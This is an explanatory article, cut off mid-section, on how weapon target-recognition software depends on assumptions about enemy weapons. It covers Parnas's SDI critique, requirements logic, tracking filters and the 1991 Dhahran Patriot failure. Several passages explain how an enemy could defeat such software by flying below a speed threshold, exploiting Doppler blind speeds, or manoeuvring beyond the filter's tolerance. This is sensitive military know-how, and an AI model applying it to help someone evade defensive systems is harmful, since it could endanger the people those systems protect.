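# Specifying target-recognition software for weapons when the enemy's characteristics are unknown or changing

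## How weapon software recognises a target and what it assumes about the enemy

Target-recognition software is the part of a weapon system that identifies objects from sensor measurements, so that the system or its operator can fire at them or leave them alone. Air-defence batteries, warships, missile-defence systems and some guided missiles depend on it. Engineers usually write it years before its first use in combat, and they base it on properties of particular enemy weapons, such as their speed, how sharply they turn, how much radar energy they reflect, their temperature and their shape. A property that the software relies on is a *threat characteristic*. Designers rarely know all of these characteristics. Some are secret, some are estimates from a few observed test flights, and the enemy may change others after the software has entered service. It is therefore difficult to specify in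 advance what the software must do about objects whose properties the designers do not know or cannot count on.

### From echo to engagement

For example, a ground battery might use a radar and interceptor missiles to defend a city from a short-range ballistic missile falling towards it.

The battery first has to detect the incoming missile. Its radar sends out pulses of radio energy and measures distance by how long the echoes take to return. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from 150 kilometres away. The receiver also produces random electrical noise, so the software counts a signal as a detection only if it rises above a set level. A low level lets noise through as false detections, but raising it too far makes the software miss faint echoes from real objects. To choose the level well, an engineer needs a figure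 for the strength of the enemy missile's echo, and this is the first guess about the enemy. The returning energy falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a missile reflects a sixteenth of the expected energy, the radar detects it at half the expected distance. For a missile flying at 1,200 metres per second, detection at 50 kilometres instead of 100 cuts the warning from about 83 seconds to 42.

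The software then tracks the target. One echo gives only a rough position, so the software needs more measurements to find where the missile is heading. The time between two successive measurements of the same target is the *sampling period*. The software uses these measurements to build a *track*, its running estimate of the object's position and velocity. For each new measurement, it projects the track forward and searches only the *range gate*, a limited region around the predicted point, ignoring echoes from outside. Because every measurement contains some error, a noise filter blends the new measurement with the prediction. How much weight each should get depends on how far the missile's motion can depart from a smooth fall, which engineers specify in a setting called *process noise*. If they set it for an object that only falls, the filter will treat a real turn as measurement error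 and smooth much of it away.

Classification uses the track and any other sensor data to assign the object to a class, such as "ballistic missile" or "aircraft". The part of the software that does this is the *classifier*. An object's *signature* is the pattern it produces in a sensor. The classifier may apply written rules, compare the signature with stored templates, or run a model trained on examples. Telling a real warhead from a decoy built to look like one is called *discrimination*.

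The last step before firing is the engagement decision, for which the software combines the target's class with the predicted point of impact, the number of interceptors left and commanders' rules. An operator may have to confirm the shot, or the system may fire by itself when only seconds remain. Afterwards the software estimates whether the interceptor destroyed the target, which also depends on an assumption about what a destroyed target looks like on radar.

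The order of the stages matters because each one processes only what the previous one passes on. If a missile leaves the range gate, its data never reach the classifier, so a better classifier would not help.

### Parnas's objection

During the American dispute over missile defence in the 1980s, Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that fire-control software, which controls the aiming and firing of weapons, "cannot be written without making assumptions about the characteristics of enemy weapons". Developers use this information to determine "the recognition algorithms, the sampling periods, and the noise-filtering techniques". If they lacked it, or knew that the enemy could change some of the characteristics on the day of battle, Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors in the software".

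David Parnas was a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, best known, according to Wordyard (2007), for "information hiding", in which each part of a program hides its inner workings from the others. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that he had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. In 1985 he joined a panel on battle-management computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned that June because he had concluded that nobody could build the shield with software the country could trust.

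Not everyone on the panel agreed with Parnas. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at Caltech, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced "that it's either feasible or infeasible", and others thought Parnas had judged a concept that was still being developed.

The functions that Parnas listed for the SDI software follow the same chain as the single battery, on the scale of a nuclear attack: warning, calculating trajectories, telling warheads from decoys, controlling the individual weapons and checking the result of each shot. Nobody could know the targets' ballistic characteristics with certainty before the battle, and the characteristics of the decoys were also unknown. Software of this kind consists mostly of tasks that the computer repeats at fixed intervals and must finish by a deadline, and developers often build a timetable for the heaviest expected load into the program. Parnas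 pointed out that the number of tasks and the work in each depend on the targets. A wrong guess about the enemy can therefore make the timetable unworkable even if every recognition rule is right.

The passage's claim that fire-control software needs assumptions about the enemy is close to a point of logic. Its claim that fatal errors are likely is less secure, because it is a forecast from Parnas's years of work on real-time software for military aircraft, and he offers no count of such errors to support it. Every air-defence system relies on assumptions about the enemy, but Parnas thought SDI would have no realistic test and no opportunity to correct them, since a nuclear missile attack would be over before anyone could change the software. Ordinary military software becomes reliable through repair in the field. Parnas described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging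 notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

### What has to be true besides the program

Requirements engineering, the study of what a program should do and how to state it, gives an exact form for the first of these claims. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) separates three sets of statements. The *requirement*, R, states what the customer wants to be true in the world, perhaps that a weapon system engages enemy warheads and spares friendly aircraft. The *specification*, S, states what the software must do with its inputs and outputs. The third set, K, contains what the project takes to be true of the world regardless of the software. According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, statements in K describe the environment "as it would be without or in spite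 of the machine". A statement in K about the enemy is a *threat assumption*.

The three sets have to stand in this relation:

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that R can be proved from K and S together, but not from either alone. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) therefore treats K and S together as the solution to the problem that R poses. This implies that a contractor who delivers software without its assumptions has delivered only part of the solution.

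Even a careful engineer cannot write a specification S that needs no assumptions K about the environment, because of the limits that Zave and Jackson place on specifications, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. A specification may not constrain the environment, so it cannot require enemy missiles to fly fast. It may mention only events and conditions that the machine shares with the environment, which for a radar system are pulses and echoes, not "enemy warhead". It also may not refer to the future. "Engage whatever is going to hit the city" is a fair requirement, but no program can carry it out as it stands. A program can only compute an impact point from past echoes, assuming that the object will keep falling as it has so far. Only K connects the echoes in the specification to the warheads and cities in the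 requirement.

An invented example shows how this works. A battery has the requirement to engage every enemy missile that comes within range and never to engage a friendly aircraft. Its specification is a single rule: engage an object if its measured speed exceeds 1,000 metres per second, and otherwise hold fire. K contains three statements:

- every enemy missile within range flies at 1,200 metres per second or more;
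- no friendly aircraft flies faster than 700 metres per second;
- the measured speed is never more than 50 metres per second off the true speed.

R follows from K and S. An enemy missile must measure at least 1,150, which is above 1,000, so the program engages it. A friendly aircraft can measure at most 750, so the program holds fire.

Suppose the enemy now fields a missile that flies at 900. The program measures its speed at somewhere between 850 and 950 and holds fire, and the missile lands. The program has satisfied S exactly. Neither a tester who compares it with S nor a reviewer who reads every line will find a fault, because the false assumption that missiles fly at 1,200 or more does not appear in the code. Parnas's phrase about errors "in the software" is a little loose here, since the software is correct with respect to its specification and the system still fails. This is also why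 he held that a proof of the program could not settle the matter.

The example can be made general. Let *m* be the speed of the slowest enemy missile, *a* that of the fastest friendly aircraft and *e* the largest measurement error. A threshold satisfies R if it is at least *a* + *e* and less than *m* − *e*, and such a threshold exists only when

*m* − *a* > 2*e*

With the original figures, the difference is 500 and twice the error is 100, so any threshold from 750 to just under 1,150 works. With a missile at 900, the usable band shrinks to between 750 and 850. The old threshold of 1,000 fails, but a team that learned of the new missile could fix the system by changing that one number. With a missile at 800, the difference is exactly 100, so no rule based on this speed measurement alone can meet the requirement in every case. The team must then measure something else, buy a more accurate radar,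 or accept a weaker requirement. When an assumption about the threat is false, the team may therefore need a different specification, or may find that no specification of the chosen kind works.

It would seem prudent to assume as little as possible about the enemy. Up to a point it is. Had the team assumed from the start only that missiles fly at 900 or more, it would have set the threshold at, say, 800 and caught the new missile. But every weakening of K narrows the band. The weakest assumption of all, that enemy missiles may fly at any speed, is certainly true and supports no threshold whatever. (Real measurement errors have no hard limit either, so a working engineer would replace "every" and "never" by required rates of success. The dependence on K remains, since the rates hold only for the enemy that K describes.)

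Zave and Jackson ask for a second proof, that K and S do not contradict each other. This proof is needed because, as Jureta points out, anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Suppose a team copies into K one intelligence report's claim that all enemy missiles fly above 1,200 metres per second and another's claim that a certain type flies at 900. The requirement then follows from K whatever the program does, so proving it does not show that the program works.

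The two parts of the argument also have to meet very different standards. The step from K and S to R requires a proof, but under the wording that Jureta quotes, each statement in K need only be "validated (checked informally) as true of the environment". Zave, summarising the paper on her website, writes that for requirements "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". An informal check is reasonable for a lift or a payroll system, since an engineer can visit the building or talk to the accountants. But engineers can't visit an enemy's missile factory, so in a weapon system the part of the environment that matters most is the part they can least inspect.

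### Assumptions that nobody has written down

In the speed example, someone had to write "1,200" into a document, where a colleague could read it and object. The developers of a trained classifier instead collect recorded signatures, label each with the correct class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on most of the examples. Nobody states what enemy missiles are like. The collection of examples takes the place of K, and the classifier relies on the assumption that objects in battle will resemble those in the collection. That assumption is usually not written down in a form that someone could check.

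Suppose the developers train a model on several thousand recorded tracks in which every missile flew above 1,200 metres per second and every aircraft below 700. If the model classifies by speed, it will place the boundary somewhere between these two values. The data give no reason to put it at 750 rather than 1,100, because both separate the examples perfectly, so a missile at 900 may fall on either side. The model may also not use speed at all. If all the missile recordings came from one test range and all the aircraft recordings from another, the background noise in the first range's radar could separate the classes just as well. K would then contain the assumption that enemy missiles arrive with that noise. No one would have approved this assumption in writing, but no one has to approve it when it is implicit in a file of several million numbers.

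The written specification, S, is also often less exact for a trained model than for a threshold. With a threshold, S is a rule that anyone can apply by hand. With a trained model, the developers often can specify only that its output should agree with the labels, which doesn't determine how it should classify an object that resembles none of the examples. They can recover part of K by recording where each example came from, which versions of which weapons it covers and under what conditions the sensor captured it. This record shows what the data contain, but not which features the model relies on.

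Writing in 1985, Parnas distrusted artificial intelligence programs that encoded the rules of thumb of human experts, because "One never knows when the program will fail". He asked whether any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at missiles in ballistic flight. If no one can, there are no expert rules to encode. The same problem can affect a model trained on examples, which does not need an expert's rules but still needs correctly labelled examples, and the defender may have none of an enemy's newest decoy.

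### Three ways for a threat assumption to be false

Parnas described two situations. In one, developers write the software without knowing the enemy's characteristics. In the other, the enemy can change those characteristics on the day of battle. Enemies change their weapons for many reasons, only some of which involve the defender's software, so it helps to divide the second situation by reason.

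A characteristic may be *never known*. In this case, the defender has not observed the missile in flight, and the figure of 1,200 metres per second was an estimate or a value taken from a similar weapon. Better intelligence or a wider margin can help. Anyone who asks where the number came from can at least see that it is uncertain.

A characteristic may be *known and later changed*. The figure was right when the engineers wrote it down, but the enemy then adopted, for its own reasons, a heavier warhead or a cheaper motor that made the missile slower. The documents still look well founded because the figure came from a real measurement. Whether the system recovers depends on how soon the defender learns of the change and how long it then takes to update the software.

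The enemy may also have chosen the missile's speed in response to the software. It learns or guesses that the battery ignores objects slower than 1,000 metres per second, so it builds a missile that flies at 900. The failure looks the same as in the other cases, since the same missile arrives at the same speed and the same program holds fire. The difference matters when the defender tries to repair the system, because K was supposed to describe the world regardless of the machine, and now part of K depends on S. If the defender lowers the threshold to 800, the enemy has a reason to build a missile that flies at 750.

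Statistics gathered beforehand also lose much of their value. Suppose a classifier fails on one missile shape in a hundred. If the enemy chooses a shape for unrelated reasons, and each is equally likely, there is a one per cent risk that it will be the shape the classifier misses. But an enemy who knows which shape that is can choose to build only that shape, and the classifier will then miss every missile.

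An assumption may still hold against such an opponent if making it false would be physically impossible or would put the opponent at a serious disadvantage. Speed is a partial example. On a simple calculation that ignores air resistance and the curvature of the earth, a ballistic missile's maximum range is the square of its launch speed divided by the acceleration of gravity. This gives about 147 kilometres at 1,200 metres per second, but only 83 at 900. An enemy who launches the missile more slowly to get below the threshold therefore loses more than two fifths of its range, and may have to move the launchers closer to the front. An enemy who finds a way to brake the missile during its descent loses much less range.

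## Sampling periods and the Patriot failure at Dhahran

Between one look and the next, a radar receives no information about a target. The simplest way to place the range gate is to assume that the target keeps its last measured velocity. If it accelerates instead, at a rate *a* throughout the sampling period *T*, it ends up away from the predicted point by a distance of

½ × *a* × *T*²

With a sampling period of half a second, a target that accelerates at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity, ends up 3.75 metres from its predicted point. At 300 metres per second squared, the distance is 37.5 metres. If the range gate extends 20 metres either side of the predicted point, the software will find the first target and lose the second.

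### How often the radar has to look

An engineer can rearrange the formula to find the longest sampling period that keeps the target inside the gate. If the gate extends a distance *d* from the predicted point, that period is √(2*d*/*a*). For a gate of 20 metres, it is 1.15 seconds at the lower acceleration and 0.37 at the higher, so a target that accelerates ten times as hard must be sampled about three times as often. The designer also has to allow for faded echoes. If the radar misses one look at the harder-turning target, the next comes a second after the last good measurement, and by then the target is 150 metres from the predicted point. A wider gate would help, but it would admit more noise and more echoes from other objects, which the software might attach to the track by mistake.

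Research papers on radar scheduling state these assumptions openly. In *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026), the simulated target keeps a constant velocity between looks, apart from a noise term for manoeuvres. Cox and van Rossum (2025), in *Split-Aperture Phased Array Radar Resource Management for Tracking Tasks*, let the software look at a target as rarely as once every five seconds or as often as six times a second. Their most agile class of target has typical accelerations of 20 to 35 metres per second squared. When they gave an ordinary radar only a small share of its time for tracking, it held fewer tracks if all the targets were within 70 kilometres than if they ranged out to 250 kilometres. Nearer targets return stronger echoes, but a fast-manoeuvring target close to the radar needs more frequent looks. Cox and van Rossum also set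 a minimum rate of looks, partly to protect against unexpected manoeuvres, though how well this works depends on how far the manoeuvres depart from what was expected.

### Speeds that the radar cannot tell apart

A single look usually consists of many pulses, and the time between pulses also limits what the radar can measure. When a target approaches, each echo travels a slightly shorter path than the one before and arrives at a different point in the radio wave's cycle. The software computes the target's speed from this change, called the Doppler effect. But the receiver measures only the point in the cycle, not how many whole cycles the path has shortened by.

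Suppose the wavelength is 3 centimetres and the radar sends 10,000 pulses a second. A target approaching at 100 metres per second moves 10 millimetres between pulses, which shortens the signal's round trip by 20 millimetres, or two thirds of a wavelength. A target receding at 50 metres per second lengthens the round trip by one third of a wavelength, so its echo arrives at the same point in the cycle. The radar therefore measures the approaching target's speed as minus 50 metres per second. This error is called *aliasing*, and it also makes wagon wheels seem to turn backwards in films.

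According to *Unambiguous Delay-Doppler Recovery from Random Phase Coded Pulses* (2020), the highest speed that a radar can measure without ambiguity is the wavelength divided by four times the interval between pulses. In this example, that limit is 75 metres per second in either direction, and speeds that differ by a multiple of 150 metres per second give the same reading. The two invented missiles from the previous section, flying straight at the radar at 1,200 and 900 metres per second, would therefore both read as zero. If the radar discards stationary echoes to remove hills and buildings, it will also discard the missiles.

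More pulses per second would widen the range of speeds the radar can measure but shorten the maximum distance. At 10,000 pulses a second, an echo from beyond 15 kilometres returns after the next pulse has left, and the receiver cannot determine which pulse produced it. To avoid this ambiguity out to 100 kilometres, the radar would have to slow to 1,500 pulses a second, and then it could measure speeds only up to about 11 metres per second.

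Engineers commonly deal with this by measuring at two or more pulse rates. At 9,000 pulses a second the readings repeat every 135 metres per second, so the missile at 1,200 reads as minus 15 instead of zero, and the software looks for a speed that fits both readings. Both 1,200 and minus 150 fit, because the pair of readings repeats every 1,350 metres per second. The software can choose between them only if its designers have specified the range of speeds to expect. Designers who expected only aircraft might allow for 675 metres per second in each direction, and their program would then record the incoming missile as an aircraft flying away.

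*Sub-Nyquist Radar Systems* (2018) notes that when software resolves distance by this method, a small error at one pulse rate can produce a large error in the result "with no indication that this has happened". The same arithmetic applies to speed. If noise shifts the second reading from minus 15 to zero, the speed that fits both readings jumps from 1,200 to 1,350, or to zero.

*Range-Doppler-Acceleration Estimation for Fast-Moving and Accelerating Targets* (Neuberger, Kollecker and Käske, 2026) sets out the limitations of the alternatives. The software can compare the Doppler reading with the change in the target's distance during the look, but this requires a long look and a wide band of frequencies. Measuring the Doppler shift inside a single pulse requires a suitable waveform, a transmitter that is on for much of the time, and a strong enough echo, which depends on the target. Varying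 the interval between pulses makes it harder to pick out weak echoes beside strong ones. *Beyond the Doppler Dilemma* (2026), on weather radar, recovers speeds from irregularly spaced pulses, and its method could extend to other targets for which a suitable statistical model of the Doppler response exists. A missile that the enemy has not yet used cannot be observed repeatedly, as rain can, to build such a model.

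Even with the ambiguity resolved, the processing usually assumes that the target's speed stays constant during the look. Neuberger and colleagues simulated a target that accelerated at 300 metres per second squared, from 500 to about 680 metres per second within a look of 0.6 seconds. When they processed the echoes as if the acceleration were zero, the energy spread over many speed readings and the peak fell by nearly 20 decibels, a factor of almost 100. A loss of that size would cut the detection range to about a third under the fourth-power rule for echoes. The peak was sharp again when they used the correct acceleration. Their method tries many accelerations and keeps the one that gives the strongest peak, so the designer doesn't have to know the acceleration in advance. Someone still has to decide how wide a range to try, and every extra value adds computing time.

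### The load on the computer and the radar

Two early missile-defence designs illustrate Parnas's point that the computer's timetable depends on the targets. In *Ballistic Missile Defense*, Davis and Couch calculated the computing load for a system of around 1980. Updating one track took about 3,000 instructions. With 300 targets and 20 looks a second at each, the computer had to execute 18 million instructions a second for tracking alone, and respond to each look within 50 milliseconds. Safeguard, an American missile-defence system with a computer designed in the 1960s, faced a peak load of about 10 million instructions a second. A single processor could then execute at most 1.5 million, so the designers had to combine ten.

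The 300 objects and the 20 looks a second are both assumptions about the enemy. Davis and Couch note that a missile's upper stages, panels and decoys can break up on re-entry into thousands of objects. Targets that turn harder need more frequent looks. The load also depends on how well the software sorts warheads from debris, because Davis and Couch's design tracks an object less often once the software has dismissed it. If the software dismisses 250 of the 300 objects and looks at each of those only once a second, the load falls to 3.75 million instructions a second. If the enemy's decoys are so good that the software can't dismiss any objects, the load returns to 18 million, and a computer bought to handle 10 million will start to miss its deadlines.

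Processors have since become so fast that 18 million instructions a second is a trivial load. Radar time is still limited, because each look takes time to send and receive. In the simulations by Cox and van Rossum, a look lasts between 4 and 64 milliseconds. A look of 20 milliseconds, repeated twice a second, takes up 4 per cent of a radar's time, so a radar that handles one target at a time can track 25 such targets if it does nothing else. If the targets manoeuvre hard enough to need six looks a second, it can track eight. Cox and van Rossum propose dividing the antenna so that it can follow several targets at once, which raises the limit by an amount that also depends on the targets.

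### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

During the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire because its software searched for the Scud in the wrong place. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing agency of the US Congress, wrote the main account, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), after interviewing the Army's software staff and examining parts of the program itself.

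The Army originally intended Patriot for Europe, against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 miles per hour). To avoid detection, a battery was to move often and operate for only a few hours at one site. The Army later adapted the system to short-range ballistic missiles. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student seminar paper that draws on press reports and congressional records, dates the first flight tests of that software to 1986. But nobody had used Patriot against Scuds before the Gulf War. A Scud flies at about Mach 5 (3,750 miles per hour, according to GAO), and the batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel mostly stayed in fixed positions. By 25 February, Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been running continuously for over 100 hours.

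Patriot also used the range gate to confirm a target: if an object with the characteristics of a Scud appeared inside the gate at the next look, the software treated it as a Scud and went on tracking it. To place the gate, the software needed the object's velocity and the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds for the calculation. The computer, a 1970s design, had registers only 24 bits long, and the conversion lost a little precision. The resulting error grew in proportion to the time since the computer had last started. GAO calculated its effect:

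| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These figures are not quite consistent with the rest of the report. Dividing each shift by its clock error gives a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the speed given elsewhere in the report, 3,750 miles per hour, is 1,676 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Israeli measurements put the shift after eight hours at 20 per cent, which with GAO's 55 metres implies a gate about 275 metres across. At a shift of 50 per cent the target reaches the edge of the gate, and Patriot officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud from that point on. The discrepancy in speed does not affect the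 outcome, because at either speed the gate at Dhahran was off by at least twice its own width.

The Army had known of the problem for two weeks. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against attaching external recorders, which they feared might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February their data showing the 20 per cent shift reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy but believed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

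On 21 February the office warned users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a correction was on its way, but it did not say how long was too long. Anyone with the Israeli figure could have worked that out, since a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours means 50 per cent after 20. According to GAO, the officials never used the data for this purpose. They also thought crews did not need more detailed guidance, since they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

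According to Saǧlam, the cassettes with the new software left the United States on 23 February, without the highest delivery priority, and reached Riyadh on the 24th. They arrived in Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the Scud hit the barracks.

### Why the errors did not cancel

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (*SIAM News*, July 1992), Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pointed out a gap in GAO's explanation. He first identified the source of the lost precision. One tenth has no finite representation in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and cutting it off to fit the register makes it too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error comes to 0.34 seconds.

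But a prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on how long the computer has been running. If the software had converted both times in the same way, both would have been about 0.34 seconds too small, and subtracting one from the other would have almost cancelled the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would have been about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels two millimetres.

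Skeel reports that "further inquiries" found the cause. While adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, and the whole error of 0.34 seconds remained in the difference. With pulses a second apart, the program would have placed the Scud where it would be after 1.34 seconds. Using the old, less accurate conversion throughout would have put the gate in the right place.

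Skeel does not name his source for this, and GAO does not mention it. His explanation is still the more convincing one because it explains why the error grew with the total running time, which truncation alone does not.

### What the case says about threat assumptions

The software failed at Dhahran because of an arithmetic fault, which changed conditions of use exposed. The failure resembles the "subtle but fatal errors" that Parnas had forecast six years earlier, but it did not happen because the Scud was unknown to the software. Although the Scud was outside Patriot's original design, the Army had adapted Patriot to ballistic missiles before the war and modified the software six more times during it, using what it learned from each Scud launch. Someone could have found the fault without any information about Iraq, by reading the code carefully or running the system for a few days in a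 laboratory. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

A rough comparison using the figures in GAO's table suggests that the longer running time made the clock error fatal, and that the missile's speed only made the failure happen sooner. The comparison assumes that the gate was the same size for every target. After four hours of running, which was within the original plan, the clock error would have shifted the gate by about 27 metres for a Scud, and the system could have tracked it. An aircraft at Mach 2, a target Patriot's designers had expected from the start, would have been outside the gate after about 60 hours.

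The enemy's weapon may have contributed indirectly. If Skeel is right, the mismatch arose because programmers were hurriedly changing old code to deal with faster targets. Saǧlam cites the commander of the American Patriot crews in Israel, who said that wartime changes made in two weeks would normally have taken two years. A false or outdated assumption about the threat can thus do harm through the repairs it requires. This is the best support for Parnas's forecast in the Dhahran case, but it depends on an explanation for which Skeel names no source.

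A correct range gate also might not have saved the soldiers. Saǧlam reports that a separate GAO review found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war. The true rate may have been higher, since so little data was recorded, but a shot at the Dhahran Scud could easily have missed.

The assumption that "a battery runs for only a few hours at a time" belongs in K, as defined in the previous section, but it is not a threat assumption because it concerns the defender's own soldiers. The Patriot Project Office could have checked it by asking the crews at Dhahran how long they had left their computer on.

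## Noise filtering and targets that manoeuvre unexpectedly

At Dhahran, a clock error put the range gate in the wrong place. Even with a perfect clock, the gate's position would have depended on an assumption about how the missile would move before the next radar measurement. That assumption is built into the noise filter, also called a tracking filter. A measurement away from the predicted point could be a random error or the start of a turn, so an engineer has to decide in advance how much weight the filter should give it.

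### The alpha-beta filter

One of the simplest tracking filters keeps two numbers for each direction in space, a position *x* and a velocity *v*. Once every sampling period *T*, it predicts the target's next position on the assumption that the velocity has not changed:

*x′* = *x* + *T* × *v*

The radar then supplies a measured position *z*. The difference between measurement and prediction is the *residual*, *r*:

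*r* = *z* − *x′*

The filter uses the residual to correct both numbers, and the cycle starts again:

new *x* = *x′* + α × *r*

new *v* = *v* + (β / *T*) × *r*

Alpha (α) and beta (β) are fixed numbers, called gains, that the engineer chooses. If α is 0, the filter ignores the measured position, and if α is 1, it uses the measurement as its position estimate. Beta determines how much the filter changes its velocity estimate in response to the residual.

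Suppose a track shows a missile 60,000 metres away and approaching at 1,200 metres per second, and the radar measures its distance once a second. The filter predicts that the next measurement will be 58,800 metres. If the radar measures 58,700 metres, the residual is −100 metres. A filter with α = 0.5 and β = 0.167 updates the distance to 58,750 metres and the approach speed to about 1,217 metres per second. A filter with α = 0.9 and β = 0.736 updates them to 58,710 metres and about 1,274 metres per second. The second filter is more accurate if the missile really sped up, but less accurate if the residual came from measurement error.

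Constant velocity is a false assumption even for a missile that only falls. Gravity changes its velocity by 9.8 metres per second every second, enough to leave the first filter's predictions about 59 metres behind. *Comparison of Four Filtering Options for a Radar Tracking Problem*, by Lawton, Jesionowski and Zarchan, reports that a plain alpha-beta filter performed appreciably worse than three more elaborate filters in a test on a simple ballistic target that stayed above the atmosphere and made no manoeuvres. Engineers can add gravity to the prediction because it acts on every missile alike. Air resistance is harder to add because it depends on the missile's mass and shape, which are threat characteristics. A deliberate turn depends both on those characteristics and on the enemy's choice.

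### A steady track or a quick response

Benedict and Bordner (1962), in *Synthesis of an optimal set of radar track-while-scan smoothing equations*, judged filters on noise reduction and on the ability to follow manoeuvres together, and worked out which filter did best on the combined measure. Their result ties the two gains together:

β = α² / (2 − α)

The engineer then has only α left to choose. To see what the choice costs, take a target that accelerates steadily at a rate *a*. Its velocity changes by *a* × *T* in each period, and the filter changes its own estimate by (β / *T*) × *r*. The filter keeps pace only when the two are equal, so the residual grows until it reaches

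*r* = *a* × *T*² / β

The predicted position then stays this far behind the target until the turn ends. With a sampling period of one second and an acceleration of 100 metres per second squared, about ten times gravity, the lag is 600 metres for α = 0.5 and 136 metres for α = 0.9.

The quicker filter lets more noise through. Blair (1992), in *Fixed-Gain, Two-Stage Estimators for Tracking Maneuvering Targets*, gives a formula for the share of the measurement error's variance (its average squared size) that remains in the corrected position:

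[2α² + β(2 − 3α)] / [α(4 − 2α − β)]

For α = 0.5 this is 0.583 divided by 1.417, or 41 per cent. For α = 0.9 it is 1.105 divided by 1.317, or 84 per cent. The table gives two more results of the same calculation, for a radar with a typical (standard) error of 50 metres.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| β under the Benedict-Bordner rule | 0.167 | 0.736 |
| Lag of the predicted position at 100 m/s² | 600 m | 136 m |
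| Noise variance left in the corrected position | 41% | 84% |
| Noise variance in the predicted position | 65% | 285% |
| Typical error in the estimated velocity | 10 m/s | 45 m/s |

The last row matters most for firing an interceptor, which has to head for where the missile will be some seconds later. Over ten seconds, a velocity error of 10 metres per second adds 100 metres to the error in the predicted position, and a velocity error of 45 metres per second adds 450 metres. The steadier filter is therefore much better against a missile that doesn't turn, but much worse against one that does. To choose between the filters, the engineer has to assume something about how likely the enemy's missile is to turn.

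### Process noise as a threat assumption

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced around 1960, goes through the same cycle but calculates its gains from stated assumptions. Blair sets it out in five equations. In slightly simplified notation, the first two make the prediction:

*x′* = *F* *x*

*P′* = *F* *P* *F*ᵀ + *G* *Q* *G*ᵀ

The other three make the correction:

*K* = *P′* *H*ᵀ (*H* *P′* *H*ᵀ + *R*)⁻¹

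new *x* = *x′* + *K* (*z* − *H* *x′*)

new *P* = (*I* − *K* *H*) *P′*

The list *x* contains the position and velocity. The matrix *F* moves the list forward by one period, in the simplest case by adding *T* times the velocity to the position. The matrix *P* describes the uncertainty of the estimate. *H* picks out the position, which is what the radar measures, and *R* is the variance of the measurement error. *K* holds the gains, which correspond to α and β / *T*. *I* is the identity matrix, a raised ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped, and a raised ⁻¹ means the inverse. *Q* is the process noise, the variance of the acceleration that the motion model leaves out, and *G* converts that acceleration into changes of position and velocity.

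*R* and *Q* enter the equations in much the same way, but the evidence for them is very different. An engineer can measure *R* by pointing the radar at an object whose position is known, but *Q* depends on a prediction of what enemy missiles will do.

If the radar looks at regular intervals and the two variances stay constant, the Kalman gains settle down to fixed values, and the filter becomes an alpha-beta filter. Blair shows that those values depend on a single number, the *tracking index*:

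Γ = *T*² × σ_w / σ_v

In this formula, σ_v is the typical measurement error (the square root of *R*) and σ_w is the typical unpredicted acceleration (the square root of *Q*). The gains α and β follow from Γ² = β² / (1 − α) and β = 2(2 − α) − 4√(1 − α).

An engineer can also reverse this calculation to get the acceleration from the gain. For the radar with an error of 50 metres and a sampling period of one second, α = 0.5 corresponds to an unpredicted acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, a little more than gravity, and α = 0.9 to about 148, or 15 times gravity. (Blair's formula relates β to α slightly differently from the Benedict-Bordner rule, giving β = 0.172 and 0.935 for the two filters.) Someone who arrives at α = 0.5 by trial and error has therefore made roughly the same assumption about the enemy as someone who enters 12 metres per second squared as the process noise,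 but without writing down an acceleration that an intelligence officer could dispute.

Blair states that the Kalman filter is optimal, meaning that no other method has a smaller average squared error, when the equations of motion and measurement are linear and both kinds of error follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. But the model also treats unpredicted accelerations as random, each independent of the last. A missile in a deliberate turn violates this assumption because it accelerates in the same direction from one look to the next. An acceleration of 100 metres per second squared is also eight times the typical size used in the steadier filter.

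The filter's calculated uncertainty, *P*, does not increase in response to a turn. The measurement *z* appears only in the fourth equation, while *P* depends on *F*, *Q*, *R* and the timing of the looks, so *P* is the same however far the predictions are from the measurements. If *Q* is too small, the filter will report a wrong position with a small margin of error.

### How a turn breaks the track

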